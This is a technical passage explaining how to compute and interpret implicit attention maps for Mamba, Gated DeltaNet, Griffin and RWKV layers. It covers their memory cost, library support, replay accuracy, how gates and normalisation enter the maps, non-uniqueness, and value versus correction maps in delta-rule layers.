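Neither factor can exceed 1. For a block of the map whose rows all come after $c$ and whose columns go up to $c$, we can scale the queries by the first factor and the keys by the second, then multiply the two matrices. A factor may round to zero, but then the true weight is negligible.

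The squares along the diagonal have no such boundary, because their rows and columns cover the same tokens. Yang, Wang and colleagues cut each square into smaller ones and use the slow formula only in the smallest. *Gated Slot Attention for Efficient Linear-Time Sequence Modeling* (2024) encounters the same instability and cites this second level of chunking as the remedy. *REWY* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the running sums within each chunk from the middle of their range, which halves the largest exponent. In a chunk of 64 tokens with a constant decay of 0.5, this lowers the largest factor from about $9 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{9}$. For stronger decays, the code falls back to pairwise or sub-chunk calculation.

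The running sums need enough precision. Near 1,000, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent only every fourth whole number, so the difference between two neighbouring sums is lost. Storing the sums in 32 bits or restarting them in every chunk avoids this.

### Memory and computation

A full map for 32,768 tokens has about 1.07 billion entries per head, or 2.1 GB at two bytes each. Almost half of those entries are in the upper triangle, which is empty. The log of queries, keys and decays for the same head takes about 17 MB, assuming queries and keys of 128 numbers each and one decay per token. Doubling the length of the text doubles the size of the log and quadruples that of the map.

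Storing the full maps for all 2,304 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8 27B would take 4.9 TB at this length. Wang and Wang's log for Qwen3.5-27B, which also has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers, takes 957 KiB per token, or about 32 GB for the whole text, excluding the queries.

Mamba-1's maps take up much more space because it has one per channel. The 130-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 1,536 channels each, for a total of 36,864 maps. At 32,768 tokens they would fill 79 TB, and keeping the 16 terms of each map separate would take 16 times as much. Even at 2,048 tokens, the maps need 309 GB. The log has only 1,568 numbers per token and layer (1,536 step sizes, plus 16 numbers each for $B$ and $C$), which comes to 2.5 GB at 32,768 tokens.

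Storing a complete set of maps rarely makes sense. The final row of all 2,304 heads in Qwen3.8 27B takes only about 150 MB at 32,768 tokens, and an average over channels can be computed by summing the channels' maps one row at a time. This solves the memory problem, but the computing time is still quadratic.

### What current libraries return

Most researchers get their softmax maps from Hugging Face's Transformers library by setting the `output_attentions` option. According to Hugging Face's *Model output tracing*, the library attaches a hook to a declared class of attention layer and collects the layer's second output. A Gated DeltaNet layer has no attention map to return. Zhang and colleagues count 36 such layers out of 48 in Qwen3-Next, so the option can give maps for at most 12 layers. The first map in the list may not come from the first layer of a hybrid model, so it helps to check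 which layer each map belongs to.

The library flash-linear-attention provides many of the fast kernels for these models, but its GLA model doesn't return attention maps. In a copy of the code stored on Hugging Face in September 2025, the model accepts `output_attentions`, warns that the option is unsupported, and sets it to false. Users can add their own recorder, but one attached only to the chunked kernel will miss generated tokens, because the library's layer code sends a single token to a step-by-step kernel and longer inputs to whichever kernel the user has configured.

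TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, can recompute the map for Mamba-2. The function `compute_effective_attention`, in its `ssm2_mixer` module, builds $L \circ (CB^\top)$ from recorded activations. It takes $B$ and $C$ after the convolution and computes the decays from the recorded step sizes. A companion function does this for all layers at once.

By default, the function leaves out the step size that scales each write, but an option includes it. The map reproduces the layer's output only with this option on. If two tokens have the same $CB$ product and the same later decay, but step sizes of 0.1 and 2, the default map gives them equal weights, even though the layer multiplies the second token's input by a factor 20 times as large. The hook on the convolution works only while the model reads a prompt, so mapping generated text requires running it through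 the model again as a prompt.

Mamba-1 has less software support. TransformerLens has an adapter for it but describes the model as having no attention. The PyPI package *Mamba Lens* records Mamba-1's activations, which researchers can use to compute the maps themselves. Ali and colleagues also published code with their paper.

### When a replay differs from the original run

Prefix caching can leave a recording with most of its columns missing. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, serving software saves time by reusing the earlier work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how a hybrid model's cache holds the softmax layers' keys and values for the reused text, but only a saved state for the Mamba layers. The weights on the reused tokens can therefore still be recomputed for the softmax layers but not for the Mamba layers.

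The serving engine vLLM saves a state for Qwen3.5-9B every 528 tokens, according to Wang and Wang. If a prompt of 10,000 tokens matches an earlier one up to token 9,800, the engine restarts from the state at token 9,504, and a recorder captures only the last 496 tokens. Its weights for those tokens are correct, but the contribution of all earlier tokens appears as a single vector, the decayed old state times the query. Turning off prefix caching during recording prevents this.

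A replay can match the original run exactly. Wang and Wang found their replayed states identical, bit for bit, to those from an uninterrupted run. Their log also records the positions where the original run rounded the state to its storage format, and the replay rounds at the same positions. A replay that skips this rounding computes the same formula, but its results may differ in the last digits.

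Such differences are usually harmless, but low-precision states can make them larger. In these tests, Qwen3.5-9B keeps its recurrent state in 32-bit numbers, while Falcon-H1-7B, a hybrid with Mamba-2, keeps its state in bfloat16. If an entry of a bfloat16 state is 1.0 and a token adds 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1.0. The formula still gives that token a weight, although its write never changed the entry. This rounding happens at every step during generation but only between chunks while the model reads a prompt, so replaying generated text as one long prompt can retain small writes that the original run lost. Wang and Wang found that short bfloat16 states were so sensitive to rounding that their system never restores a Falcon state from before token 1,568.

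Exact states do not guarantee the same text either. In long-context tests, 92 per cent of the outputs from Wang and Wang's system matched vLLM's token for token. They attribute the mismatches to near ties between candidate tokens, where small numerical differences between batches can change which token is chosen. A replay should therefore use the recorded tokens rather than generate them again.

Approximate caches cause a more serious mismatch. One such method, SuffixReplay, starts from an empty state and rebuilds it from at most 512 cached positions. In Wang and Wang's own implementation, only 33 per cent of the outputs agreed with vLLM's, and accuracy on a variable-tracking task fell by 13 to 17 per cent at 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. If a model answered using such a cache, a map computed later from the full text would assign weights to thousands of tokens whose writes were never in the state.

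## Gates, convolutions and normalisation inside the map

An exact replay gives only the map of the recurrence. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2025) also writes the Mamba block's convolution, activation function and output gate as matrices, and multiplies them with the recurrence's matrix to get one matrix for the whole block.

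Their notation uses $M$ for the convolution, so the core matrix, called $M$ in the earlier formulas, becomes $\hat\alpha$ from here on.

### The Mamba block as a chain of matrices

For one channel, the column vector $x$ contains the output of the block's input projection for each of the $L$ tokens. The block's input and output projections mix channels but not tokens, so Zimerman and colleagues leave them out of the map.

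The short convolution comes first. It replaces each input with a weighted sum of that input and the ones just before it, usually three. The weights $f_0, f_1, f_2, f_3$ are learned and are the same for every text. The convolution's matrix $M$ has $f_0$ along its main diagonal, $f_1$ along the diagonal below, and so on.

The activation is the SiLU function, which is not linear:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u \cdot \sigma(u), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

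Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. Once a researcher has recorded the convolution's output $u = Mx$ for a given text, each $\sigma(u_j)$ is a known number. The activation multiplies each $u_j$ by $\sigma(u_j)$, so on this text it has the same effect as a diagonal matrix $Z$ with entries $Z_{jj} = \sigma(u_j)$.

The core matrix $\hat\alpha$ follows. Finally, the output gate multiplies the result at position $i$ by $w_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)$, where $g_i$ comes from a linear projection of token $i$. That is another diagonal matrix, $W'$. The whole chain is

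$$y = W'\,\hat\alpha\, Z\, M\, x = Hx, \qquad H_{ij} = w_i \sum_{s=j}^{\min(i,\,j+3)} \hat\alpha_{is}\,\sigma(u_s)\,f_{s-j}.$$

Each cell of $H$ combines up to four cells of the core matrix, because token $j$'s input enters the recurrence at position $j$ and at the next three positions.

In the earlier three-token example, the third row of the core matrix is (0.45, 1.8, −1). Suppose the filter adds half of the previous input to each input, and ignore the activation. The first token's weight becomes 0.45 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.35, the second's becomes 1.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, and the third's stays at −1. The first token's weight triples because half of its input also enters the state at the second position. An output gate of 0.1 then scales the row to (0.135, 0.13, −0.1).

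The gate can also be negative, since SiLU dips to about −0.28 for moderately negative inputs. A negative gate reverses every sign in the row, so you cannot tell from the sign of a cell in the core matrix alone whether the token raised or lowered the channel's final value.

The formula leaves out biases. If the convolution adds a constant to its output, part of $y$ does not come from any token, and $Hx$ omits that part. Comparing $Hx$ with the value recorded just before the output projection reveals the difference.

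### Normalisation in Mamba-2

Mamba-2 has the same chain with one map per head in its core, but the convolution filter and the output gate still differ between the channels of a head. As *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes, the convolution and activation also act on the vectors that serve as keys and queries, but not on the gate or the step sizes. Applying them to the keys and queries changes the values in $\hat\alpha$ but not the form of $H$.

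The new step is a normalisation after the output gate. Dao and Gu added it because their larger models tended to become unstable in training. It is an RMS normalisation, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The coordinates in a group share one divisor, so for any one channel the step is again a diagonal matrix, with one factor per token:

$$H = N\,W'\,\hat\alpha\,Z\,M.$$

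The formula that Zimerman and colleagues print for $N$ subtracts the mean before squaring, so it divides by the standard deviation, whereas RMS normalisation divides by the root mean square. For a head with the two outputs 3 and 4, the root mean square is 3.54, and RMS normalisation returns about 0.85 and 1.13. The printed formula divides by 0.5 and returns 6 and 8, about seven times as much. Standard layer normalisation would also subtract the mean from the outputs themselves and return −1 and 1.

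The correct diagonal entry for token $i$ is one over the root mean square of its group, times the channel's learned scale if the layer has one. The printed matrix has one entry per head, but the product needs one per token within each head. These look like notation errors and don't affect the method, but implementing the printed formula will give rows of the wrong size.

Normalisation applied after the gate can cancel the gate's scaling. If the gate multiplies both outputs by 0.1, they fall from 3 and 4 to 0.3 and 0.4, but the root mean square falls by the same factor, so the normalised outputs are still 0.85 and 1.13. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* makes the general point that a reduction before normalisation need not remain a reduction afterwards. A small gate value therefore suppresses a channel only if the gates of the other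 channels in its group are larger. A map that includes $W'$ but not $N$ can show an almost empty row for a token whose output is of normal size.

Zimerman and colleagues compare the normalisation to softmax, since both rescale each row by an input-dependent factor. The comparison is loose because the RMS divisor depends on the values and on every channel in the group, not just on the weights, and does not make the row sum to one.

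*Transformers to SSMs* (2024) simplifies the Mamba-2 block by dropping both this normalisation and the activation after the convolution, which removes $N$ and $Z$ from the product.

### Griffin

Griffin's recurrent block has nearly the same layout. De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*, send the block's input through two parallel linear layers. One branch goes through a convolution four tokens wide and then the recurrence, with no activation in between. The other goes through a GeLU, a function similar to SiLU, and becomes the output gate. The recurrence for one channel is

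$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a_t^2}\; i_t\, x_t, \qquad a_t = a^{c r_t},$$

where $i_t$ and $r_t$ are gates between 0 and 1, $a$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, and $c = 8$. Unrolling it as before gives the core weights

$$\hat\alpha_{ij} = (a_i \cdots a_{j+1})\,\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\; i_j,$$

and the whole block is $H = W'\hat\alpha M$, with the GeLU values in $W'$. The derivation by Zimerman and colleagues contains a slip here too. To express the gate in terms of the other branch, they apply that branch's projection a second time where they should undo it. The slip does no harm, because $W'$ contains the recorded gate values and does not depend on how one writes the function that produced them.

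The core weights contain no query and can't be negative, so any negative cell in Griffin's whole-block matrix comes from the convolution or the output gate. The formula also limits how fast the map can change, because the gate $r_t$ is at most 1 and so $a_t$ can't fall below $a^8$. De and colleagues initialise $a^8$ between 0.9 and 0.999, so at the start of training a single token can reduce the weights of the tokens before it by at most 10 per cent. A token with $r_t = 0$ leaves the earlier weights unchanged and adds nothing to the state. De and colleagues designed the gate to skip uninformative tokens in this way and contrast it with Mamba's selection mechanism, which can reset the state.

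### RWKV-4

RWKV-4 differs from the others because it keeps a denominator. In Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), *RWKV*, the core of the layer is a weighted average of the values up to position $i$, computed separately in each channel:

$$\mathrm{wkv}_i = \frac{\sum_{j<i} e^{-(i-1-j)w + k_j}\, v_j + e^{u+k_i}\, v_i}{D_i}, \qquad D_i = \sum_{m<i} e^{-(i-1-m)w+k_m} + e^{u+k_i}.$$

The learned constant $w$ sets the decay, and $u$ adjusts the weight of the current token. The weights are simply the factors in front of the values:

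$$\hat\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{-(i-1-j)w+k_j}}{D_i} \quad (j<i), \qquad \hat\alpha_{ii} = \frac{e^{u+k_i}}{D_i}.$$

The weights are positive and each row sums to one, as in a softmax map. But the formula has no query, and the receiving token cannot change the ratio of two earlier tokens' weights, just as it could not in the earlier example with a one-number state. The receiving token affects the row only through its own key and the sigmoid output gate, which scales the row so that it sums to less than one.

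The matrix formula that Zimerman and colleagues give for RWKV-4 uses the wrong indices for some keys. The numerator for an earlier token contains the key $k_t$ instead of $k_j$, and the sum in the denominator repeats $k_i$ instead of using each token's own key. If $t$ stands for the receiving token $i$, the same key appears in every term and cancels. The weights would then depend only on the positions, and RWKV-4 would fail their test for attention, which requires coefficients that depend on the input.

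A three-token example shows the difference. Suppose the decay halves a weight at every step, $u = 0$, and the tokens' values of $e^{k}$ are 4, 1 and 1. In the third row, the numerators are 2 (4 × 0.5), 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The printed formula gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 whatever the keys are.

RWKV has no convolution but uses a similar operation called token shift, which blends each token's input with the previous token's before the layer computes the gate, the key and the value. Zimerman and colleagues ignore the shift for the values. Their map therefore puts all of a value's weight on one token, although in the original layer a share $1-\mu$ of the value's input comes from the token before. A convolution matrix with $\mu$ on the diagonal and $1-\mu$ just below it would restore this share. Since each input channel has its own $\mu$ and the value projection then mixes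 the channels, an exact version has to treat each input channel separately.

The paper's appendix treats RetNet and HGRN the same way, as a core matrix between diagonal matrices. However, the method requires the recurrence to keep channels separate. S5, an older state space model, mixes channels inside its state, so Zimerman and colleagues conclude that one matrix per channel cannot describe it and that it needs a higher-order tensor.

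### Which parts matter

To measure how much each factor contributes, Zimerman and colleagues removed factors from the map of an image model, Vision-Mamba-Small, but ran the model itself unchanged. They converted each version of the map into a heatmap with the same attribution method, separated foreground from background, and compared the foreground with hand-drawn object outlines for ImageNet photographs. The comparison is scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, averaged and given here in per cent.

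| Factors in the map | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 62.51 | 79.60 |
| All except the activation | 62.41 | 79.32 |
| All except the output gate | 55.78 | 75.11 |
| Core matrix only | 53.19 | 72.39 |
| All except the convolution | 50.64 | 70.01 |
| All except the core matrix | 26.01 | 42.99 |

The complete map scores clearly higher than the core matrix alone, and the activation makes little difference. Zimerman and colleagues take the results as evidence that the core, the convolution and the gate are all needed. But removing only the convolution does worse than removing the convolution, the gate and the activation together. Adding the gate and the activation to the core matrix alone lowers the score by 2.55 points, whereas adding the gate to a map that already contains the convolution raises it by 6.73. One therefore can't assume that each added factor brings the map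 closer to the model.

The paper doesn't explain this interaction. The measure may contribute to it, because the convolution smooths the map. Neighbouring patches of a photograph often belong to the same object, so a smoother heatmap could match the outlines better without matching the model's computation better. The table also covers only one small image model and doesn't show how much the scores vary. There is some evidence from text, where Zimerman and colleagues fine-tuned an RWKV model to classify film reviews, then added or removed words in the order of their scores. Including the output gate gave consistently better results. This test measures how the model responds, so it is more relevant here than agreement with human outlines.

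### What frozen coefficients leave out

Like the core matrix, the diagonal matrices contain coefficients frozen at the values recorded on one text. The output can therefore depend on a token that has zero weight.

Consider a gate computed from one token that scales the input of another:

$$y = \sigma(x_2)\cdot x_1, \qquad x_1 = 2,\; x_2 = 0.$$

The gate is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the output is 1. In the map, $x_1$ has a weight of 0.5 and $x_2$ has a weight of 0, so the map attributes the whole output to $x_1$. But raising $x_2$ moves the gate towards 1 and the output towards 2, and lowering it moves the output towards 0.

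Forgetting has the same effect inside the recurrence. Suppose the first token leaves a state of 10, and the second writes nothing and sets the decay to 0.01. If the layer reads the state directly, the output is 0.1, with weights of 0.01 for the first token and 0 for the second. If the second token had left the state alone, the output would have been 10, so this token reduced it by 9.9. In the map, the first token's column fades abruptly from the second row onwards, but no cell shows that the second token caused the fading.

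Softmax maps have the same problem because they also treat their weights as fixed. However, a token in a softmax row can take weight from other tokens only by receiving weight itself, so a token with almost no weight has taken almost none from the others. In a gated recurrence, a token can erase everything before it and still have zero weight in the map.

The derivative shows exactly what is missing. Since $H$ depends on $x$, the product rule gives

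$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = H_{ij} + \sum_k \frac{\partial H_{ik}}{\partial x_j}\, x_k.$$

The first term is the cell of the map. The second describes how a change in token $j$ alters the weights of all tokens, including its own. In the gate example, the derivative is 0.5 with respect to $x_1$ and $0 + \sigma'(0) \times 2 = 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ with respect to $x_2$. The output is therefore equally sensitive to small changes in either token, although their weights are 0.5 and 0.

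In a real block, the second term has many sources. Mamba-1 computes its keys, queries and step sizes from the convolved input, so each token affects the coefficients at its own position and at the next few. A token's step size also changes the decay of everything already in the state. In Mamba-2, the normalisation at position $i$ depends on every earlier token that still affects any channel of the group.

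Zimerman and colleagues note that a first-order approximation can express any mixing layer as a matrix. That matrix differs from $H$ because it uses the full derivative, including both terms, and describes how the output responds to small changes in the given text. $H$ contains only the first term and describes how the existing output splits into a sum.

Derivatives don't give such a split, because the products of each derivative and its input need not sum to the output. In the gate example with $x_2 = 2$, the output is 1.76, but the sum is 2.18. A researcher therefore has to choose between a table whose entries sum to the output and one that shows how the gates respond to small changes. Neither table captures the effect of a large change, such as deleting a word.

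Gates may also do more than scale a signal. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives parameter settings under which gated recurrent networks use elementwise multiplications to reproduce linear self-attention exactly. After training, linear recurrent networks with such multiplications effectively implemented this construction, while LSTMs and GRUs, which are older gated designs, did not. In networks of this kind, a gate can supply one of the factors in the attention computation, so freezing it treats part of the matching between tokens as a constant.

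### Many maps for one output

A researcher who multiplies $H$ by $x$ and gets the layer's output has checked the arithmetic. This does not show that $H$ is the right map, because many other matrices pass the same check. If $E$ is any matrix with $Ex = 0$, then

$$(H+E)\,x = Hx + Ex = y.$$

In the gate example, $x_2$ is 0, so we could give it a weight of 100 and still get the correct output.

The three-token recurrence has inputs 10, 1 and 2. If the layer reads the state directly at each step, its outputs are 10, 7 and 4.3. The diagonal matrix with entries 1, 7 and 2.15 reproduces these outputs. Read as an attention map, this matrix would mean that each token takes information only from itself. Such a diagonal matrix exists for any channel in which no input is zero.

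*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) analyses a related problem in softmax attention. It calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. A row of weights for $L$ tokens has $L$ unknowns, but the output of a head with $d_v$ coordinates supplies only $d_v$ equations. When $L > d_v$, the weights can therefore change in at least $L - d_v$ independent directions without changing the output. For a text of 512 tokens and a head dimension of 64, that is at least 448 directions.

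Requiring each row to sum to one removes only one more direction. The weights must also stay non-negative, but softmax weights are strictly positive, so each can change slightly. So infinitely many valid attention rows generally give the same output.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no influence on the output. They call the rest effective attention. In BERT, a transformer for text analysis, the correlation between raw and effective attention fell as the text grew beyond 64 tokens. BERT's middle layers put a lot of weight on a separator token, and this peak vanished from the effective attention. Effective weights can be negative, so they no longer form a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

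This remedy does not work for Mamba-1. A channel has one number per token, so row $i$ has $i$ unknowns and only one equation. The part of the row that affects the output is therefore always proportional to the inputs. For the third row of the example, that part is (0.41, 0.04, 0.08), which is the inputs (10, 1, 2) scaled down. The decays, keys and queries affect only the scale. In layers with a matrix state, each row is more constrained because the value vectors supply one equation per coordinate. Even so, at position 1,000, with values of 128 coordinates, at least 872 directions remain free.

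One reply is that the way a layer computes its weights is evidence too, along with the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could have produced it in the first phase of its computation, where it computes the weights. A softmax layer computes particular weights from particular queries and keys, even if other weights would have given the same output. Similarly, the cells of the core matrix follow from the recorded keys, queries and decays, while those of the diagonal matrix in the example do not.

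This reply is weaker for the whole-block matrix, because a gated block multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and the analyst chooses which one to treat as the weight. If $c_i$ is the recurrence's output at position $i$, the gated output is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,c_i = g_i\,\sigma(g_i)\,c_i$. Zimerman and colleagues freeze the gate and trace $c_i$ back to earlier tokens. One could just as well freeze $\sigma(g_i)\,c_i$ and treat $g_i$ as the value. Both versions use only numbers that the block computes, and with $g_i = 2$ and $c_i = 4.3$, both give an output of 7.57. The first spreads this output over the earlier tokens, while the second assigns all of it to the receiving token.

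Published descriptions of Griffin differ in where they put the input gate $i_j$. Zimerman and colleagues include it in the attention weight, whereas *MetaLA* (2024) includes it in the value vector. If the gate is 0.1, a token's weight is ten times as large in the second version and its value vector is one tenth the size. Both versions are valid, but heatmaps of their weights would look quite different.

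Zimerman and colleagues have reasonable grounds for their choice. They want the most accurate implicit attention representation they can build, and each factor in it corresponds to one operation of the block, in the order the block applies them. They also argue that the parts around the core affect how tokens mix, because the convolution makes the map local and smooth, while the gates and activations let it express sparse, nonlinear patterns. A map of the core alone would miss these effects. Treating different architectures alike also makes it possible to compare them and to reuse explanation methods built for transformers. Following the recurrence back to earlier tokens suits the purpose of an attention map better than assigning everything to the receiving token, even if the algebra permits both.

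Their strongest argument is that explanations built on $H$ did better than explanations built on the core matrix in tests that delete parts of the input. This supports $H$ over the core matrix, but not over the other matrices that reproduce the same output, because the experiments did not include a version with the gate as the value or with the input gate moved out of the weight.

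## Delta-rule layers, where later tokens edit earlier ones

The choice of what to count as the value is hardest to avoid in layers that use the delta rule, such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). A token in these layers adds its value vector to the state and also removes part of what earlier tokens wrote, so we can trace an output either to the tokens' values or to the edits the layer made with them.

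### Writing the error instead of the value

When a token with key $k_t$ arrives, the product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the vector that the state already returns for that key. Plain linear attention adds the new value on top of it. DeltaNet, the simplest delta-rule layer, subtracts the old answer from the new value and writes the difference:

$$u_t = \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t), \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + u_t k_t^\top.$$

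The vector $u_t$ is the correction, and the gate $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. DeltaNet scales every key to length one, so with $\beta_t = 1$ the new state returns $v_t$ for the key $k_t$, and with $\beta_t = 0.5$ it returns the midpoint between $v_t$ and the value the old state returned for $k_t$.

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as learning during the forward pass. The state is a small linear model that maps keys to values, and each token takes one gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$ with learning rate $\beta_t$. Plain linear attention also takes a gradient step, but on an objective whose gradient doesn't depend on the size of the error. If a key repeats with the same value, plain linear attention doubles the stored value, whereas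 in DeltaNet at full write strength the error is already zero, so the state doesn't change.

In a two-token example, the first token has key (1, 0) and value (3, 5), the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (10, 0), and both are written at full strength. Before the second write, the state returns 0.6 × (3, 5) = (1.8, 3) for the second key. The correction is (10, 0) − (1.8, 3) = (8.2, −3), so the state now returns exactly (10, 0) for that key, where plain linear attention would return (11.8, 3). Because the two keys overlap, the second write also changes what the state returns for the first key, from the correct (3, 5) to (7.92, 3.2).

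The delta rule seems to help with recall. On synthetic tasks in the same paper, DeltaNet scored 100 per cent on recalling pairs from the prompt, against 90.4 for Mamba and 80.8 for GLA, though it did much worse than Mamba on a memorisation task (52.8 against 89.5). The scores for the other models came from an earlier publication, so the comparison isn't tightly controlled.

Gated DeltaNet shrinks the old state before it computes the error. With $u_t = \beta_t(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)$, the update is

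$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + u_t k_t^\top = \beta_t v_t k_t^\top + S_{t-1}\,\big[\alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\big].$$

Unlike the decay, the matrix $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ removes content only along the direction of the current key.

### Still one number per token pair

In the right-hand form, each step multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a new term, so we can unroll it as before. Write $M_m = \alpha_m(I - \beta_m k_m k_m^\top)$ for the matrix at step $m$. (With a single index, $M$ is neither an attention map nor the convolution.) The first two states are

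$$S_1 = \beta_1 v_1 k_1^\top, \qquad S_2 = \beta_1 v_1 k_1^\top M_2 + \beta_2 v_2 k_2^\top,$$

and in general

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} \hat\alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \hat\alpha_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top M_{j+1} M_{j+2}\cdots M_i\, q_i.$$

The weight is again a single number that multiplies every coordinate of $v_j$. A Gated DeltaNet head therefore has exactly one map, like a softmax head, even though its update is more complicated than Mamba-2's.

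The DeltaNet paper by Yang and colleagues gives this map for the case without decay and suggests that it could interest people who study how recurrent networks work. Its formula for a single cell omits the write strength $\beta_j$, which the matrix version a line later includes. When $\beta_j = 0.1$, the printed cell formula gives a weight ten times too large.

DeltaNet also has a short convolution after the query, key and value projections and a normalisation before the output projection. We can add both to the map in the same way as for Mamba-2.

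### Computing a row backwards

The formula appears to need a product of large matrices for every cell. But all the cells in a row end in the same vector $q_i$, so we can start there and work towards the beginning of the text. Let $p$ be a working copy of the query. For each token $j$, from $i$ down to 1, compute

$$\hat\alpha_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top p, \qquad\text{then replace } p \text{ with } \alpha_j\,(p - \hat\alpha_{ij}\, k_j).$$

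The replacement multiplies by $M_j$ without building the matrix. It reuses the weight we just computed, so each token needs one dot product and one vector update. With keys of 128 coordinates, a row over 32,768 tokens takes about 13 million multiplications per head.

After each token in the sweep, we subtract the part of the query that the token accounted for and compare only the remainder with earlier keys. If $\beta_j = 1$, the remainder has no component along $k_j$.

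For the two-token example, set every decay to 1 and let the query at the second position be (0, 1). Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8, which is the second token's weight. The carried query becomes

$$(0, 1) - 0.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.48,\ 0.36),$$

and its dot product with (1, 0) gives the first token a weight of −0.48. The row is (−0.48, 0.8).

Gated DeltaNet's matrices never lengthen the carried query $p$. Its keys also have length one and its write strengths are at most 1, so no remaining weight can be larger than the current length of $p$. We can therefore stop the sweep once that length falls below a threshold such as 0.001. If the query starts with length one and the decay stays at 0.99, this happens after about 690 tokens at the latest.

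We can compute a complete map by running all the rows together. At step $j$, the array holds the carried queries of every token from $j$ onwards, and one matrix-vector product gives all of column $j$. The total computation grows with the square of the text's length. The matrix formula in the DeltaNet paper needs a matrix inverse, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the length. This is one reason Yang and colleagues don't use the formula for training.

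The same calculation also works forwards, with each later token editing the stored keys of earlier tokens by multiplying them by its matrix. In the example, the second token changes the first key from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), and the edited key's dot product with the query is again −0.48.

### Two maps for one output

The query (0, 1) has no overlap with the first key, (1, 0), yet the first token has a weight of −0.48. This weight comes from the second write. The layer subtracted 0.6 times the first value from the second before storing it. The query retrieves 0.8 of the result, so the first token's weight is 0.8 × −0.6 = −0.48.

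We could instead stop the trace at the correction. The state is a sum of corrections, so the output is also

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} (\alpha_i\cdots\alpha_{j+1})\,(q_i^\top k_j)\, u_j.$$

These weights have the same form as Mamba-2's but apply to the corrections instead of the values. We call this table the correction map and the earlier one the value map. In the example, the correction map's row is (0, 0.8).

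| | Value map | Correction map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | −0.48 × (3, 5) | 0 × (3, 5) |
| Token 2 | 0.8 × (10, 0) | 0.8 × (8.2, −3) |
| Output | (6.56, −2.4) | (6.56, −2.4) |

Implicit maps are again not unique, but here both versions come directly from the layer's equations. The value map shows how the output depends on the information each token supplied. If we change one value vector and hold the keys and gates fixed, the output changes by exactly that token's weight times the change. The correction map shows which writes the query reads from, whatever information went into them.

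The value map and the correction map differ in which skipped edits they account for correctly. Without the first edit, the second correction would be the full value (10, 0), and the output would be (8, 0). The value map gives this result, since removing −0.48 × (3, 5) from (6.56, −2.4) leaves (8, 0), but in the correction map the first token contributes nothing, so removing it leaves the output unchanged. Without the second edit, the state would contain only the first value, and the query would return (0, 0). The correction map gives this result, but removing the second token's value from the value map leaves (−1.44, −2.4), because this doesn't undo the second token's erasing.

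In general, skipping token $j$'s edit removes $(k_j^\top p)\,u_j$ from the output, where $p$ is the carried query when the sweep reaches $j$. This term combines the value map's propagation with the correction map's vector. It is the right measure of the effect of skipping one edit, but the terms for all tokens no longer sum to the output. In the example, they sum to (5.12, −4.8).

The value map and the correction map differ more sharply when a key repeats. Suppose a text assigns the value $v_1$ to a key and later assigns $v_2$ to the same key, with a write strength of 1 and no decay. When a query then matches the key exactly, the layer returns $v_2$, so the value map's row is (0, 1). The correction map's row is (1, 1), because the query matches the key equally well at both positions. The second correction is $v_2 - v_1$, which cancels the first write. A heatmap of the correction weights would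 therefore show a strong link to $v_1$, even though the layer had already replaced it.

If the two values are the same, the second correction is zero, so the correction map assigns the whole output to the earlier mention, while the value map assigns it to the later one. Neither assignment is wrong, because skipping either mention alone would leave the output unchanged.

Unlike the value map, the correction map shows which token erased an earlier token's value. Suppose the second token has the same key as the first and a value of zero, so it only erases. In the value map, the first token's weight drops to zero and the second token contributes nothing, so no cell shows which token caused the loss. In the correction map, the second token contributes $-v_1$. This applies only to erasure by the delta rule, because neither map has a cell for the loss from $\alpha_t$.

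Training code computes parts of the correction map. Zhang and colleagues write the output of a chunk as a contribution from the incoming state plus a causal table of query-key products times the corrections. Anyone who takes such a table out of a fast kernel and treats it as a map over the original values will get the wrong weights. A quick test is to multiply the table by both sets of vectors and see which reproduces the output. To convert a correction map into a value map, we need a further triangular table that records how much of each value went into each correction. For the two tokens here, that table is

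$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (0,\ 0.8)\,T = (-0.48,\ 0.8).$$

The value map is the better default for explaining which words a prediction drew on, because values come from tokens, while corrections already mix several tokens. Finding where the layer overwrote something requires the corrections.

### Every token in between matters

In Mamba-2, the weight on an earlier token also depends on the tokens between it and the current one, unlike a softmax score before normalisation. Each token in between affects that weight only through a positive decay, which scales the weights on all tokens before it by the same factor.

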